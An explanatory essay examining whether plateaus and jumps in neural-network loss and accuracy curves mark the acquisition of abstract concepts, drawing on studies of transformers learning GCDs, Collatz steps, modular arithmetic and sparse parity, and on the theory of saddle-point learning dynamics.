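# Whether loss and accuracy curves show when a neural network learns a new abstract concept

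## What the curves measure, and what it means to acquire a concept

Charton (2023), in *Learning the greatest common divisor*, trained a small neural network to find the largest whole number that divides two numbers. In one run, the training error stayed flat for about 100 rounds, each of 300,000 fresh examples. Then, between rounds 188 and 193, the network's accuracy on pairs whose greatest common divisor is 3 rose from 0.2% to 93%.

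A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called weights. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the outputs match known right answers. Researchers follow its progress by plotting the error, or the share of right answers, against training time. The curve often bends gently, but sometimes it hardly changes for a long stretch (a plateau) and then moves fast (a jump). Researchers use "concept" to mean, roughly, a rule or property, such as divisibility by 3, that applies to cases that were not in the training data. They disagree about whether a jump marks the moment when a network acquires a concept.

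The disagreement matters in practice because the curves take almost no effort to record, while looking inside a network takes far more work. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that if an ability can appear after a little extra training, tests on a half-trained model offer limited assurance about the finished one.

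### Loss, accuracy and the record of a run

At each training step, the network receives a small batch of examples, 256 number pairs in Charton's case, and an algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The loss measures how far the network's predictions are from the right answers. An epoch usually means one pass through a fixed collection of examples, but Charton's program generated new pairs throughout, so an epoch there means 300,000 examples. The 100 flat epochs are roughly 117,000 steps.

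For tasks with a definite answer the usual loss is cross-entropy. The network outputs a probability for every possible answer, and the loss depends only on the probability p that the right answer receives:

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here N is the number of examples, xᵢ is an input, and yᵢ is its right answer. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 97 possible answers has a loss of ln 97, or about 4.57. The loss is 0.69 if the network gives the right answer a probability of 50%, and 0.01 if it gives it 99%.

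Accuracy is a cruder measure than loss. It is the share of test questions for which the network's most probable answer is exactly right. Suppose that on one question a wrong answer has a probability of 0.5 while the probability of the right answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45. The loss on that question falls from 4.6 to 0.8, but the accuracy stays at zero. A further rise to 0.51 lowers the loss by only about 0.13 but makes the network's answer correct. If this last rise happens on most questions at about the same time, the accuracy curve rises sharply while the loss curve barely changes.

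The meaning of an accuracy score also depends on the test questions. Charton used two test sets. The first contained random pairs of numbers, whose greatest common divisor is k with probability 6/(π²k²), so about 61% of pairs have the answer 1 and under 7% have the answer 3. The second contained the divisors from 1 to 100 in equal shares. A network that received its numbers in base 997 scored 61.3% on the random pairs but got only one of the hundred divisors right, namely 1. Because so few random pairs have the answer 3, the jump from 0.2% to 93% on that divisor adds only about six percentage points to accuracy on the first set.

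Researchers keep the test data apart from the training data because a network can memorise its training examples, so only unseen examples can show whether it has learned a rule. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small networks on tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. For division modulo 97, they trained the network on half of the table and tested it on the other half. They found that accuracy on unseen data can jump long after a network has fitted its training data, and they called this grokking. Training accuracy was close to perfect within 1,000 steps, but test accuracy took nearly 1,000,000 steps to get there. Test loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 because the network was giving less and less probability to the right answers, a change that did not show in test accuracy, which stayed near chance.

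Charton's set-up has no such gap between training and test curves. There are a trillion possible pairs, so the same one almost never appears twice in training, and even the training loss reflects new cases. Charton relates the late learning of small primes to grokking, and the plateau and jump do look alike. But memorising a training set cannot explain the plateau here, because the run has no fixed training set.

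Any claim about when a network changes internally depends on checkpoints, which are copies of the network that researchers save at chosen training steps and examine later. The spacing between checkpoints limits how precisely researchers can date a change. Charton tested the network once an epoch, so the five-epoch jump consists of six measurements.

Two runs can also follow different courses when they differ only in their seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights. Charton lists two networks for base 2401 with no stated difference in set-up. One reached 90% accuracy on divisor 2 at epoch 39 and on divisor 3 at epoch 346. The other reached it on divisor 3 first, at epoch 117, and on divisor 2 at epoch 399. When a single run reaches a given accuracy on each divisor, and even the order in which it does so, may therefore be due to chance. Power and colleagues repeated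 most experiments with three seeds, and used seven where they measured how long generalisation took.

### Three senses of having a concept

Even with a perfect record of a training run, we would still have to decide what counts as having the concept. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists speak of representation, separates the information an internal state carries from whether its format makes that information usable and whether the system uses it. "The network has the concept" can be a claim about the information in the network, the usability and use of that information, or the network's behaviour.

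Acquiring a concept can mean that a researcher can read it from the network's activations, the values its units produce as they process an input. The usual tool is a probe, a simple model that learns to predict the concept from the activations. The probe must be simple because the activations can contain the necessary information even before training. For example, a number's digits determine whether it is divisible by 3, so any network that passes the digits along intact carries that information before its first training step. Baker and colleagues make the same point about vision. The signals leaving the retina contain the identity of a visible object, but a simple linear readout cannot extract it until the brain has processed the signals further. Training can still change how easily a probe reads the concept, so the date of acquisition depends on how powerful a probe the researcher allows.

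Acquiring a concept can also mean that the network uses it, so that the activations carrying the concept help cause the answers. Baker and colleagues observe that a state can hold relevant information in an easily decoded form and still play no part in behaviour. To test for use, a researcher changes the activations and checks whether the answers change. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts a further condition from the philosopher Harding, that the activations must be able to misrepresent the property. For example, if a researcher overwrites the activations that mark 10 as not divisible by 3, the network should then answer as if it were.

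Acquiring a concept can also mean that the network's answers on unseen cases reflect the concept. Test accuracy measures this directly, and loss on unseen data measures it less directly.

Within one run, a probe may detect a concept, an intervention may make the network use it, and test answers may show it, all at different times. Park, Okawa and Lee (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, trained image-generating models on artificial data and found a stage at which intervening on the internals made a model manipulate a concept, although ordinary prompts could not yet bring that ability out. In a hypothetical run, a probe might first succeed at step 20,000, an intervention at step 60,000 and the test questions at step 90,000. Someone could report any of these steps as the moment of acquisition without making a measurement error. The order could also differ, since a network may use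 a concept in a form that a simple probe cannot read, in which case the probe would succeed last or never.

Charton's figure of 93% at epoch 193 dates the right answers. It leaves the other two dates open.

### A jump without a sudden cause

A sudden change in a curve need not have a sudden cause. The clearest example is also one of the oldest results in the field. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one table of weights and then by another, with nothing in between. A single table could compute anything such a network can. The network's training is complicated, but it can be solved exactly under certain assumptions.

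The solution breaks the training data into separate patterns, each linking a group of inputs to a group of outputs with some strength s. For one pattern, call the relevant first-layer weight p and the second-layer weight q. The network's own version of the pattern then has strength u = p·q, and training pushes u towards s. A change in p affects the output only in proportion to q, and a change in q only in proportion to p. While both are tiny, each holds the other back. If they start out equal, the strength obeys

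τ · du/dt = 2u(s − u),

where τ is a constant set by the learning rate. Writing a = u/s for the fraction of the pattern in place, and r = 2s/τ, turns this into the logistic equation, familiar from the growth of populations:

da/dt = r · a(1 − a), with a loss proportional to (1 − a)².

With r = 1 and a start at one millionth, the course of learning is as follows.

| Time | Fraction in place, a | Loss, relative to an untrained network |
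|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000001 | 1.00 |
| 8.5 | 0.005 | 0.99 |
| 11.6 | 0.10 | 0.81 |
| 13.1 | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| 13.8 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 16.0 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| 18.4 | 0.99 | 0.0001 |

The pattern takes about 11.6 time units to reach a tenth of its final strength and only 4.4 more to reach nine tenths. One equation governs the whole run and nothing special happens at time 12, although a graph of the loss looks like a plateau followed by a jump. In the first 8.5 units, the pattern grows five thousandfold while the loss falls by only one percent. Its proportional growth is fastest at the start, where the loss curve is flattest. If the pattern started ten times weaker, the wait would be 2.3 units longer but the visible change would still take 4.4 units, so smaller starting weights make the jump look more sudden relative to the plateau.

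The date at which the network learned the pattern depends on the convention used, and the equation gives no reason to prefer one. Saxe and colleagues compared runs by the time of half learning, which gives 13.8. Charton dated each new divisor by the first epoch with 90% accuracy, and Power and colleagues used 99%. Those thresholds were for accuracy, but applying the same fractions to a gives 16.0 and 18.4. The loss falls most steeply at 13.1, when a is one third. Another candidate is the peak in the random noise that comes from training on small batches. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, found that the noise along a pattern peaks before the network has learned that pattern completely.

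The patterns can be ordinary concepts. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, applied the theory to a toy world of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, each with properties such as moving, flying or having petals. The strongest pattern specific to some of the items separates animals from plants, and weaker ones separate bird from fish and flower from tree. The network learns them in that order, because a pattern twice as strong takes roughly half as long to learn. When it has learned to tell animals from plants but not yet birds from fish, it partly predicts that the salmon can fly, and it later corrects this mistake. A network with a single table of weights learns all the patterns at about the same time, quickly at first and then ever more slowly, so it shows neither the stages nor the mistake.

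It is unclear how far this carries over to a network that learns divisibility. In the 2013 paper, Saxe and colleagues also trained a nonlinear network on their task, and its curves stayed close to the theory, but they warned that the match probably depends on the problem. Divisibility by 3 is not a linear pattern. The example proves that steady growth can produce a jump, but it gives no evidence about whether Charton's jump arose that way.

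### Saddle points, and four views of the jump

The linear network's loss plateaus because training starts near a saddle point, where the loss has no slope in any direction but is lower a short way off in some directions. The point where all weights are zero is one example. Training that starts near a saddle point is slow until the weights have moved far enough to reach a steeper slope, and it may later pass close to another saddle point. Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, found the same pattern in several types of network, including simplified versions of the attention layers used in language models. At each saddle point the network behaves like a smaller one, and the next jump in effect enlarges it, for instance by one neuron. The same types of network can also learn smoothly from different starting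 weights, so a jump depends partly on how training began.

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, worked out how long the first plateau lasts in deeper networks. If two layers start with very small weights, making those weights ten times smaller lengthens the plateau by a fixed amount, but with three such layers it makes the plateau ten times longer. They also found that when the target combines several features and the network has a single output, the features leave the first saddle together, so a single jump may reflect more than one concept. The picture remains unproved for deep networks over a whole training run, and *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) lists this as an open problem.

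Researchers interpret plateaus and jumps in four ways. Some think the jump marks the arrival of the concept, because the network fails on cases that need the rule before the jump and succeeds on new ones after it. Others think the jump comes late, because the machinery forms during the plateau. Gopalani and Hu (2025) reported this in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* after tracking how small networks learned which parts of their input to combine. A third group argues that averaging hides most such jumps. Barez and colleagues describe how total loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear abruptly at different times. Sceptics argue that a jump need not involve a concept, because an all-or-nothing score or a slow start near a saddle point can produce the same shape.

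## The view that a sudden jump marks a new concept

The best evidence for this view comes from arithmetic. Someone who trains a network on a number theory problem knows which rules produce the answers, and can check which inputs the network began to get right during a jump. If these are exactly the inputs that share some mathematical property, it is natural to conclude that the network has begun to respond to it. Researchers have also tied jumps in language models to grammar and to the copying of repeated text, but in those cases nobody can list all the relevant inputs in advance. Two studies have matched jumps to mathematical properties over whole training runs, one on greatest common divisors and one on a function from the Collatz problem. Charton worked on both, so their methods are similar.

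### One prime at a time

The divisor study trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to output the greatest common divisor (GCD) of two numbers between 1 and a million. Each network received the numbers as strings of digits in some base. In base 10, for example, 8 and 12 became "+ 8 + 1 2", and the correct output was "+ 4". The training data consisted of such pairs and their answers, with no hint about divisors or primes.

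The base makes some divisors easy to detect. In base 10, the last digit of a number shows whether it is divisible by 2 or 5, and the last two digits show whether it is divisible by 4 or 25. The last digits don't show whether it is divisible by 3 or 7, because these primes do not divide any power of 10.

Charton found that three rules describe nearly all the answers these networks give:

1. All pairs with the same GCD get the same answer.
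2. The answer is right if the GCD is a product of primes that divide the base, provided that no prime appears too many times.
3. Otherwise, the answer is the largest of the network's correct GCDs that divides the true one.

In base 10, the GCDs up to 100 that the network gets right are 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100. It therefore answers 5 whenever the GCD is 15, and 1 whenever it is 7. Its wrong answers are still common divisors of the two numbers.

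The rules hold throughout training, so each jump adds to the list of GCDs the network predicts correctly. A base-30 network began with 17 of them. It added 25, 50, 75 and 100 around epoch 50, then 8, 24, 40 and 72 around epoch 220, and 27 and 54 at epoch 660. Each time, the network learned one new power of a prime and all products of that power with earlier entries, up to 100.

The run with the sudden jump on GCD 3 used base 1000. By epoch 84, that network predicted the same 13 GCDs correctly as the base-10 network, and the long plateau followed. Because 3 does not divide 1000, divisibility by 3 cannot be determined from a number's last digit alone. The network has to combine digits, because 3 divides a number exactly when it divides the sum of the number's base-1000 digits. Adding the digits' remainders after division by 3 is a small case of modular addition, although nobody has shown that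 the network does this.

By epoch 220 the network predicted 22 GCDs correctly. The nine new ones were 3, 6, 12, 15, 24, 30, 48, 60 and 75, which are all the numbers up to 100 that equal 3 times an earlier entry. Rule 2 must then change to allow small primes that do not divide the base, but the other two rules still hold.

The view predicts this result. Before the jump, the network gave pairs with GCD 3 the same answer as pairs with GCD 1. Afterwards it gave them different answers, even for pairs it had never seen, and a single new distinction accounts for all nine new answers. More training on pairs with GCD 3 does not obviously explain the timing. The network saw about 100,000 of them during the five epochs of the jump, but it had already seen almost four million with hardly any effect on its answers.

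The steps also appear in other network designs. Charton got broadly similar results from two older types that read their input one symbol at a time. Size made little difference. In base 30, a transformer with 300,000 weights reached 93.3% accuracy and one with 714 million reached 93.4%.

### What sets the size of a jump

If each jump marks a concept, it is tempting to read a big jump as a big concept. The divisor study allows an exact check. Since a random pair has GCD k with probability 6/(π²k²), a network that is right for every GCD on a list D, and wrong for all others, has accuracy

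A = (6/π²) · Σ 1/k², summed over all k in D.

For the 13 GCDs that the base-1000 network predicted correctly before its plateau, the sum is 1.387, which gives an accuracy of 84.3%. Charton measured 84.7% for the base-10 network, which predicted the same 13 GCDs correctly.

Suppose the network then learns a new prime p, but not yet p². For every k on the list, pk is added, and it contributes 1/(pk)², which is 1/p² times as much as k contributes. The sum therefore grows by a factor of 1 + 1/p², if we ignore the few products above 100. For p = 3, the factor is 1 + 1/9, and accuracy rises from 84.3% to 93.7%. About seven of these nine points come from the answer 3 itself, and the rest come from its larger multiples. For p = 13, the factor is only 1 + 1/169.

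The table compares what different primes would add to that network's score on two tests.

| New prime | Accuracy grows by a factor of | Gain on random pairs | Gain if GCDs 1 to 100 are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.111 | 9.4 points | 9 points |
| 7 | 1.020 | 1.7 points | 6 points |
| 13 | 1.006 | 0.5 points | 4 points |
| 31 | 1.001 | 0.1 points | 2 points |

Divisibility by 13 is at least as deep an idea as divisibility by 3. In base 1000 its test is just as short. For numbers below a million, 13 divides the number if it divides the difference between its two digits. But on random pairs the jump for 13 would be a nineteenth as large as the jump for 3, because multiples of 13 are rarer. On the other test it would be almost half as large. The size of a jump therefore depends on how common the affected cases are in the test, and anyone who watches only the overall accuracy will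 notice the jump for 3 and could easily miss the one for 13. The base-30 network's three later steps took it from 17 correct GCDs to 27, but by the formula they raised its accuracy only from 93.2% to 94.6%.

In one of Charton's experiments, the loss and accuracy curves did not reflect what the network was learning. In the runs described so far, small GCDs were far more common than large ones in training. When Charton made all GCDs from 1 to 100 equally common, the loss of a base-10 network stayed flat, and its accuracy on random pairs fell from 81% to 6% to 4% in three successive epochs. The number of GCDs it predicted correctly held at 14 or 15 over those epochs, and rose in steps from 10 to 17 over the longer course of training.

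Accuracy jumped even though the network was still sorting pairs into the same kinds of classes. One class held all pairs whose GCD is not divisible by 2 or 5. With unbalanced training, 1 is by far the most common answer in that class, so the network settles on predicting 1. With balanced training, no answer in the class is better than another, and the network's prediction drifted from 1 at epoch 266 to mostly 19 at epoch 267 and 73 at epoch 268. Most random pairs have GCD 1, so accuracy leaps whenever the prediction returns to 1, although the network has learned no new distinction. The loss barely changes when the network does learn one.

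A defender of the view can fairly reply that these are the wrong curves, and that the count of correct GCDs still rises in clean steps. But this reply weakens the claim, because choosing the right curve requires already knowing which distinctions to look for.

### Collatz steps and binary endings

The second study uses a function from a famous open problem. Take any whole number, halve it if it is even, and otherwise triple it, add one and halve the result. The Collatz conjecture holds that repeating this always leads to 1. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, trained networks to predict the outcome of a "long Collatz step", which bundles several of these steps together. Starting from an odd number n:

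1. Replace n by (3n + 1)/2, and repeat until the result is even. Call the number of repetitions k.
2. Halve the result until it is odd. Call the number of halvings k′.

From 7, for instance, the first loop runs through 11 and 17 to 26, and a single halving then gives 13, so k = 3 and k′ = 1. In general the answer is

κ(n) = [(3/2)ᵏ · (n + 1) − 1] / 2^k′.

This calculation is easy if you know k and k′, but these loop lengths depend on how the input n ends in binary. The length k is the number of 1s at the end, so 7, which is 111 in binary, has k = 3. Charton and Narayanan also proved that the last k + k′ + 1 binary digits determine both lengths. For example, numbers that end in 001 have k = k′ = 1, those that end in 1011 have k = 2 and k′ = 1, and those that end in 1101 have k = 1 and k′ = 2.

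Each pair (k, k′) corresponds to one particular ending of k + k′ + 1 binary digits. The last digit of an odd number is always 1, and each of the other k + k′ digits in the ending has a 1/2 chance of matching, so a random odd number has the pair (k, k′) with probability 2^−(k+k′). If a network is right for some pairs and wrong for all others, its accuracy is the sum of the probabilities of the pairs it gets right.

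| Newly correct pairs (k, k′) | Share of inputs added | Predicted accuracy | Measured example |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1/4 | 25% | 24.8% (base 3) |
| (2,1) | 1/8 | 37.5% | 37.3% (base 11) |
| (1,2), (3,1) | 1/8 + 1/16 | 56.25% | 55.4% (base 5) |
| (1,3), (2,2), (4,1) | 1/16 + 1/16 + 1/32 | 71.875% | 71.4% (base 27) |
| (1,4), (2,3), (3,2), (5,1) | 3/32 + 1/64 | 82.8% | 82.6% (base 9) |

Charton and Narayanan trained one network for each of the 56 bases from 2 to 57, each on about 300 million examples. Accuracy climbed in jumps from one level to the next. All 56 networks learned the same classes of input in the same order, though some got much further than others. The best, in bases 16, 24 and 32, reached 99.7% accuracy. Networks were right on over 95% of the inputs in each class they had learned, and on less than 1% of the inputs in classes they had not.

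This is stronger evidence than the GCD steps. The GCD classes depended on the base, so a sceptic could say that the network picks up patterns in the digits and that researchers read the mathematics into them. The Collatz classes depend on binary endings, which an odd base hides. In base 15, for example, the last digit does not show whether a number is odd or even. Yet when the base-15 and base-17 networks were tested on the same 100,000 inputs, each written as quite different digits in the two bases, both were right on 80,997 and both were wrong on 16,955. They differed on only 2,048.

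The pairs (2,1) and (1,2) are equally common, but the network learns (2,1) one jump earlier, so frequency alone cannot explain the order of the jumps. Charton and Narayanan explain it by the binary digits of the input. At 25%, the network treats every input as if both loops had length 1. At the next level it distinguishes inputs that end in 01 from those that end in 11, which is enough for (2,1). It then uses a third binary digit, and it learns (1,2) and (3,1) together because both depend on that digit. On this account, each jump occurs when the network starts using one more binary digit, which lets it get new classes right.

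Frequency does affect how well the networks learn. Charton and Narayanan repeated the training with all values of k from 1 to 16 equally common, which gave the networks many more examples of long loops. Networks in odd bases then learned almost nothing, and most in even bases did slightly worse than before. The odd-base networks seem to need many easy cases before they can make the first distinctions. How they find the binary ending remains unexplained. When Charton and Narayanan trained networks only to convert numbers between bases, almost all failed, except on some conversions where one base is a multiple or power of the other.

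### When accuracy overstates a concept, and when it understates one

The rules for GCDs let us compare a network's score with what it can do. In base 420 (4 · 3 · 5 · 7), the network reached 96.8% accuracy on random pairs, but it got only 38 of the GCDs from 1 to 100 right. The other 62, which include every multiple of 11 or 13, occur in only about 3% of random pairs, so someone who saw only the accuracy might well conclude that the network can find greatest common divisors.

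A network can have higher accuracy than another while getting fewer GCDs right. One base-2 network had 81.6% accuracy with 7 correct GCDs. Another, trained on a different mixture of examples, got 17 GCDs right but had only 16.5% accuracy, because its training data had too few pairs with GCD 1 for it to learn the most common answer.

In these cases the network had at least part of what the task requires, but *Studying number theory with deep learning* (Lowry-Duda, 2025) describes a network that did better than chance without the relevant concept. The task was to decide whether a number is squarefree, meaning that no square larger than 1 divides it. To prevent an easy solution, Lowry-Duda gave the network the number's remainders on division by each of the first 100 primes instead of its digits. Divisibility by 4 or 9 is hard to work out from these remainders.

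About 60.8% of whole numbers are squarefree, so a network that always answers "yes" scores 60.8%. Lowry-Duda's network reached 70.6% within two epochs and then stopped improving. The reason turned out to be simple. Only 40.5% of even numbers are squarefree, because half of them are multiples of 4, while 81.1% of odd numbers are. Answering "no" for even numbers and "yes" for odd ones is right in

½ · 59.5% + ½ · 81.1% = 70.3%

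of cases. A network that received only the remainders for 2 and 3 scored 70.1%. The early rise was real learning, but what the network had learned was that numbers with small prime factors are less likely to be squarefree. With ordinary digits as input, a network can do far better by checking for 4, 9, 25 and a few other squares, and the score is then about 97%. Lowry-Duda, paraphrasing the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, describes where this leads as "nearly 100% accuracy and nearly 0% understanding".

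A harder version of the task is to compute the Möbius function, which is 0 for numbers that are not squarefree and otherwise +1 or −1, depending on whether the number of prime factors is even or odd. Lowry-Duda's networks could not tell +1 from −1. In *On (not) learning the Möbius function*, Pozdnyakov (2026) proved a similar limit for a simpler type of network under a standard form of training. If the network receives numbers as remainders or as digits in a prime base, then for large enough numbers any feasible amount of training will almost certainly leave it no better, by any useful margin, than always answering 0. The theorem does not cover transformers as people normally train them, but Pozdnyakov expects them to fail too, so the plateau may never end for some concepts.

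Scores can also be misleading in the other direction. The base-27 network in the Collatz study had an accuracy of 71.4%, and another 21.6% of its answers were wrong by an exact power of two because it halved too few times. When k = 1, it halved at most three times, even for inputs that needed more. For 53, the first loop gives 80, and four halvings then give the correct answer, 5. By the pattern that Charton and Narayanan found, the network would stop after three halvings and answer 10.

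93% of the network's answers were either correct or off only by a factor that was a predictable power of two. An answer of 10 instead of 5 scores no better than a random number, even though the network had done the tripling and adding correctly on numbers of up to twelve digits. In base 24, where accuracy was 99.7%, 93% of the errors were within 3% of the right value.

### A concept, or a longer list of special cases

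It is still unclear what these networks have learned. If a concept is a rule that applies to unseen cases, the base-1000 network has the concept "divisible by 3" after its jump, at least for numbers up to a million. It applies the rule to new pairs and combines it correctly with what it has learned about 2 and 5.

The case for saying that the network has the concept of a greatest common divisor (GCD) is much weaker. Euclid's algorithm finds the GCD of any two numbers by repeatedly taking remainders, and someone who understands it doesn't have to learn about 7 separately, as the network does. Charton compares the network's method to a sieve, in which each new prime splits every existing class into multiples and non-multiples of that prime. By making small numbers and large GCDs more common in the training data, Charton got the network to predict up to 91 of the first 100 GCDs correctly, but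 it still learned one prime, or one power of a prime, at a time.

The Collatz networks are similar. "Halve until the result is odd" is a single instruction that applies whether a number needs three halvings or four, but the base-27 network learned particular numbers of halvings. Even the base-24 network gets every input with k of 11 or more wrong, which barely lowers its score because only about one odd number in a thousand has such a k. Charton and Narayanan conclude that none of their networks learned a general algorithm.

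Each time a Collatz network learns a new pair of loop lengths, k and k′, it almost at once computes the right formula for that pair on inputs it has never seen. The formulas all have the same shape and differ only in k and k′, so the network behaves as if it already had the general formula and lacked only a way to tell which values to use. "A list of special cases" is therefore too harsh a description. On this reading, the network does learn a concept at each jump, but a narrower one than the task's name suggests, such as "ends in 1101" rather than "long Collatz step".

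Work on single Collatz steps supports the idea that the loops are the obstacle. In *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization*, Gomezjurado Gonzalez (2026) trained transformers to apply one step, which halves an even number or triples an odd number and adds one. The networks reached practically full accuracy in all six bases tested, given enough different training numbers. But on long Collatz steps, networks using some bases stayed far from full accuracy after hundreds of millions of examples.

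The same experiments cast doubt on the jump as a sign of a new concept, because how long a network took to generalise depended on its training set. In base 8, a network trained on 2,000 different numbers took 30,000 steps to reach 90% accuracy on unseen ones. With 5,000 numbers from the same range, it took 4,000 steps. Another network, trained on 50,000 numbers from a wider range, took 2,000 steps and generalised at about the time it fitted its training data. The rule was the same each time, but only the network with 2,000 numbers showed a long delay.

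The base also mattered. To reach 90% accuracy within 30,000 steps, a network needed about 400 different numbers in base 6 and about 6,000 in base 8. Gomezjurado Gonzalez had predicted before training that base 6 would need fewer, based on how carrying works. When a number is tripled in base 6, the carry out of each digit does not depend on the carry into it. In base 8 it sometimes does, so the last digit can affect the first. Charton saw something comparable with GCDs. When small numbers were more common in training, base-10 networks learned to recognize a GCD of 3 by epoch 25 and a GCD of 7 by epoch 220, neither of which they had managed before. Each jump was spread over several epochs, during which the answers were split between the old value and the new one.

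A third task ties jumps to arithmetic. In *Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers*, Africa, Kapoor and Sorg (2025) trained networks to find the remainder when a power aᵇ is divided by c, for values of c up to 100. Between epochs 1725 and 1750, accuracy rose simultaneously from 20% to 100% for c = 23, 46, 69 and 92, all the multiples of 23 in that range. Multiples of 31, 39 and 47 showed a similar effect.

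There is a mathematical reason for a network to learn 23, 46, 69 and 92 together. The remainder on division by 46 follows from the remainders for 2 and 23, the one for 69 from those for 3 and 23, and the one for 92 from those for 4 and 23. The network had already learned to handle 2, 4 and 12 within its first 100 epochs, so 23 may have been all it lacked. If it had learned the four as unrelated special cases, there would be no reason to expect them at the same time. But the evidence for a shared mechanism comes mainly from the curves. When Africa and colleagues plotted how the network represents numbers internally, they found no clear grouping of the multiples of 23 after the jump. The jump was also small overall, since it involved only 4 of the 100 possible values of c.

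Dividing a problem into cases can be a sign of mathematical structure. Chen, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *Multiplication Beyond Groups*, trained a small transformer on multiplication modulo 165, which is 3 · 5 · 11. Multiplying by a number that shares a factor with the modulus destroys information. Modulo 15, for example, 4 · 3 and 14 · 3 both give 12, so the first number can't be recovered from the result. Mathematicians deal with this by sorting the numbers by their GCD with the modulus, which gives eight classes for 165, because multiplication within each class can be undone. The network's internal representations followed the same division, and in each of the larger classes a few regular wave patterns accounted for over 94% of the variation. These are the cases a textbook would use, although from the outside a network with eight separate procedures might look like one that has memorised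 exceptions.

Konda (2026), in *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic*, found an even closer match in a network trained to distinguish elliptic curves of rank 0 from those of rank 1. Elliptic curves are a family of cubic equations, and their rank measures how plentiful their fractional solutions are. The network was right more than 99% of the time. The weights of its most informative neuron rose and fell almost exactly as in a formula that number theorists use to estimate rank, with a rank correlation of 0.997. Such a match is stronger evidence that a network has a particular concept than a loss or accuracy curve is. But both this study and that of Chen and colleagues examined networks after training, so neither shows whether the structure appeared suddenly.

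High accuracy on unseen cases also does not show how far a rule extends. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained transformers to pick out a given digit of a number after converting it to another base. The transformers got 99.83% of unseen combinations right, but all the numbers were below 1,000, and the researchers note that the result does not prove that the method would work without limit.

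All these matches between steps and arithmetic require someone to know the arithmetic already. In *Machine learning the arithmetic of Boyd's Mahler measure conjectures*, Alfarano, Bianucci and colleagues (2026) studied a problem where much of it is unknown. Boyd's conjectures assign a fraction to almost every whole number, and that fraction is nearly always 1 divided by an integer. They trained transformers to predict how many times 2 divides this integer. Accuracy reached a first plateau and later a second, higher one, and the level of the second suggested regularities that their best formula does not fully capture. If a jump marks a concept, the rise to the second plateau should mark one. It could be a piece of number theory that nobody has written down, or a statistical regularity that happens to hold in the 250,000 cases they computed, like the one behind the squarefree scores.

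## The view that the curves show a concept late

Charton's base-1000 network trained on almost four million pairs with GCD 3 before its jump on that GCD, but its answers hardly changed during that time. If the jump marks the moment of learning, the network learned almost nothing from those pairs. Supporters of a second view think that such examples improve a network steadily throughout the plateau, and that the curves move only when the improvement is nearly complete. To test this, researchers need to know what a half-learned solution looks like inside a network. They know this for two simple tasks, finding the relevant bits in a string and modular addition.

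### Finding the relevant bits

*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studies a task called sparse parity. The input is a string of n bits, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of k of them. The network has to discover which k bits matter. For example, if there are five bits and only the first two matter, the answer for (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1) is −1, and the answer for (−1, −1, −1, +1, −1) is +1.

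Accuracy on this task doesn't show how close a rule is to the correct one. A rule that uses only one of the two relevant bits is right exactly half the time, and so is a rule that uses both of them and an irrelevant one. If three of 50 bits are relevant, there are 19,600 possible sets of three, and every wrong set scores 50%. Barak and colleagues trained many kinds of small network on fresh examples at every step. Nearly all of them stayed at about 50% accuracy for a long time and then improved rapidly to 100%.

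The gradient, which sets how training changes each weight, favours the relevant bits from the first step, so training does not find the right set by trying things at random, even though it looks that way. The five-bit example is small enough to check by hand. A single unit whose five weights all start at 1 adds up the five bits and outputs the total if it is positive, and zero otherwise. With a simple loss, training changes the weight on a bit in proportion to the average of (answer × bit), counting only inputs on which the unit is active. These are the 16 of the 32 possible inputs that have more +1s than −1s.

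- For bit 1, which is relevant, answer × bit equals bit 2, because bit 1 appears twice and cancels. Bit 2 is +1 in 11 of the 16 cases and −1 in 5, a total of +6.
- For bit 3, which is irrelevant, answer × bit is the product of bits 1, 2 and 3. It is +1 in 7 cases and −1 in 9, a total of −2.

The first step therefore raises the two relevant weights three times as much as it lowers the irrelevant ones. These totals are proportional to Fourier coefficients, so Barak and colleagues call the difference in their sizes a Fourier gap. The gap shrinks as n^(−(k−1)/2), and it takes roughly n^(k−1) examples to distinguish it from noise. A single unit cannot compute a parity, but Barak and colleagues proved that a network with enough such units learns the task, at least for even k, very large batches and particular starting weights.

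The same research explains how a network can amplify this small preference for so long without any visible effect. Barak and colleagues solved the equations for a special network that splits the input into k blocks, each with one relevant bit. The network computes a weighted sum of each block and multiplies the sums. On average, training leaves the irrelevant weights alone, and each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the relevant weights in the other blocks. If k = 3 and all weights start at 1, each relevant weight w obeys

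dw/dt = w², which gives w = 1/(1 − t).

With 1,000 bits in each block, the accuracy comes out approximately as follows.

| Time t | Relevant weight (all others are 1) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 50.0% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 50.1% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 50.8% |
| 0.95 | 20 | 55.3% |
| 0.98 | 50 | 84.8% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99.8% |

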